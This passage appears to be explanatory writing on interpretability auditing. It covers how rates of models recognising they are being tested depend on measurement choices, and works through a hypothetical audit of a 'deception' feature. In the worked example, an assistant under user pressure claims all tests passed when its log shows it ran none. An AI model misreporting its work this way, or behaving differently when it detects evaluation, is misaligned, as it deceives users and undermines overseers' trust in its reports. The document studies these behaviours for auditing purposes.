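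System cards also report how often a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this in NLA descriptions for 26% of problems in one coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. But these percentages depend on how many descriptions the researchers check per transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 did so by mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would be counted. With 200 descriptions per transcript, about 18% would be.

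The unit of measurement matters too. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of reader's notes on the Mythos Preview card, gives a rate, based on the model's activations, of about 29% of transcripts but only 6.8% of turns within them. Readers could form very different impressions of the model depending on which figure they saw.

Comparing rates between versions of a test is safer than taking a single rate literally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, the measured rate fell or stayed the same in every one.

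According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, the Mythos Preview card says that descriptions of activations can be invented, but it treats repeated mentions of a concept as solid evidence. That seems too strong for claims about beliefs, because researchers have shown that repetition indicates accuracy only for claims about the input text.

### An audit entry for the invented feature

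Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Don't come back until the tests pass." The assistant replies that all tests passed, but the log shows it ran none. A feature labeled "deception", made up for this example, activates on the word "passed".

An earlier calculation gave an 84% chance that a firing in an assistant turn marks a knowingly false statement, provided the feature's description is correct. The auditor shouldn't use that figure here because it compares false statements with fiction and fraud, which the auditor has already ruled out from the transcript. The remaining question is whether the assistant knew its report was false or was confused.

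To test whether the feature helps show that the model knew its report was false, the auditor collects 40 new conversations in which the model itself gave a false report. In 20 of them, the log made it obvious that no tests had run. In the other 20, the log was easy to misread. The feature fires in 10 of the first group and 5 of the second. If the model knew the truth in the obvious cases and not in the others, a firing doubles the odds that it knew. An auditor who was 50% sure after reading the transcript should be about 67% sure after seeing the feature fire. With so few conversations, the updated figure could reasonably be anywhere from 45% to 83%.

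The auditor then tests for causes, using 30 responses in each condition. The entry might read as follows.

| Part of the entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant reported passing tests that it hadn't run, and probably represented the report as false. |
| Strength of claim | The feature fires on some false reports. It also fires on fiction and fraud. We found no evidence that it causes false reports, and we make no claim about intent. |
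| Transcript alone | The report is false. The user had pressed for a passing result. The log was clear, but the assistant may have misread it. |
| What internals add | The feature fired on "passed". In new conversations it fired on 10 of 20 false reports with a clear log and 5 of 20 with a confusing one. |
| Rival readings | The assistant was confused. The feature responds to clear logs, or to talk of failed tests, and not to what the assistant knows. |
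| Intervention tests | Removing the user's demand cut false reports from 24 of 30 to 6 of 30. Setting the feature to zero left 23 of 30, which doesn't rule out a reduction of up to about 24 points. |
| Not covered | Other languages, and anything the feature dictionary fails to capture. |
| Confidence | The report was false: 99%. The user's demand makes false reports more common: 95%. The assistant represented this report as false: 67% (45% to 83%). It intended to deceive: no estimate. |

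The two conclusions with the highest confidence come from the log and the edited prompt. The feature affects only the third conclusion. A reader who disagrees with the auditor's starting probability can redo the calculation. For example, starting from a 20% chance that the assistant knew gives 33%.
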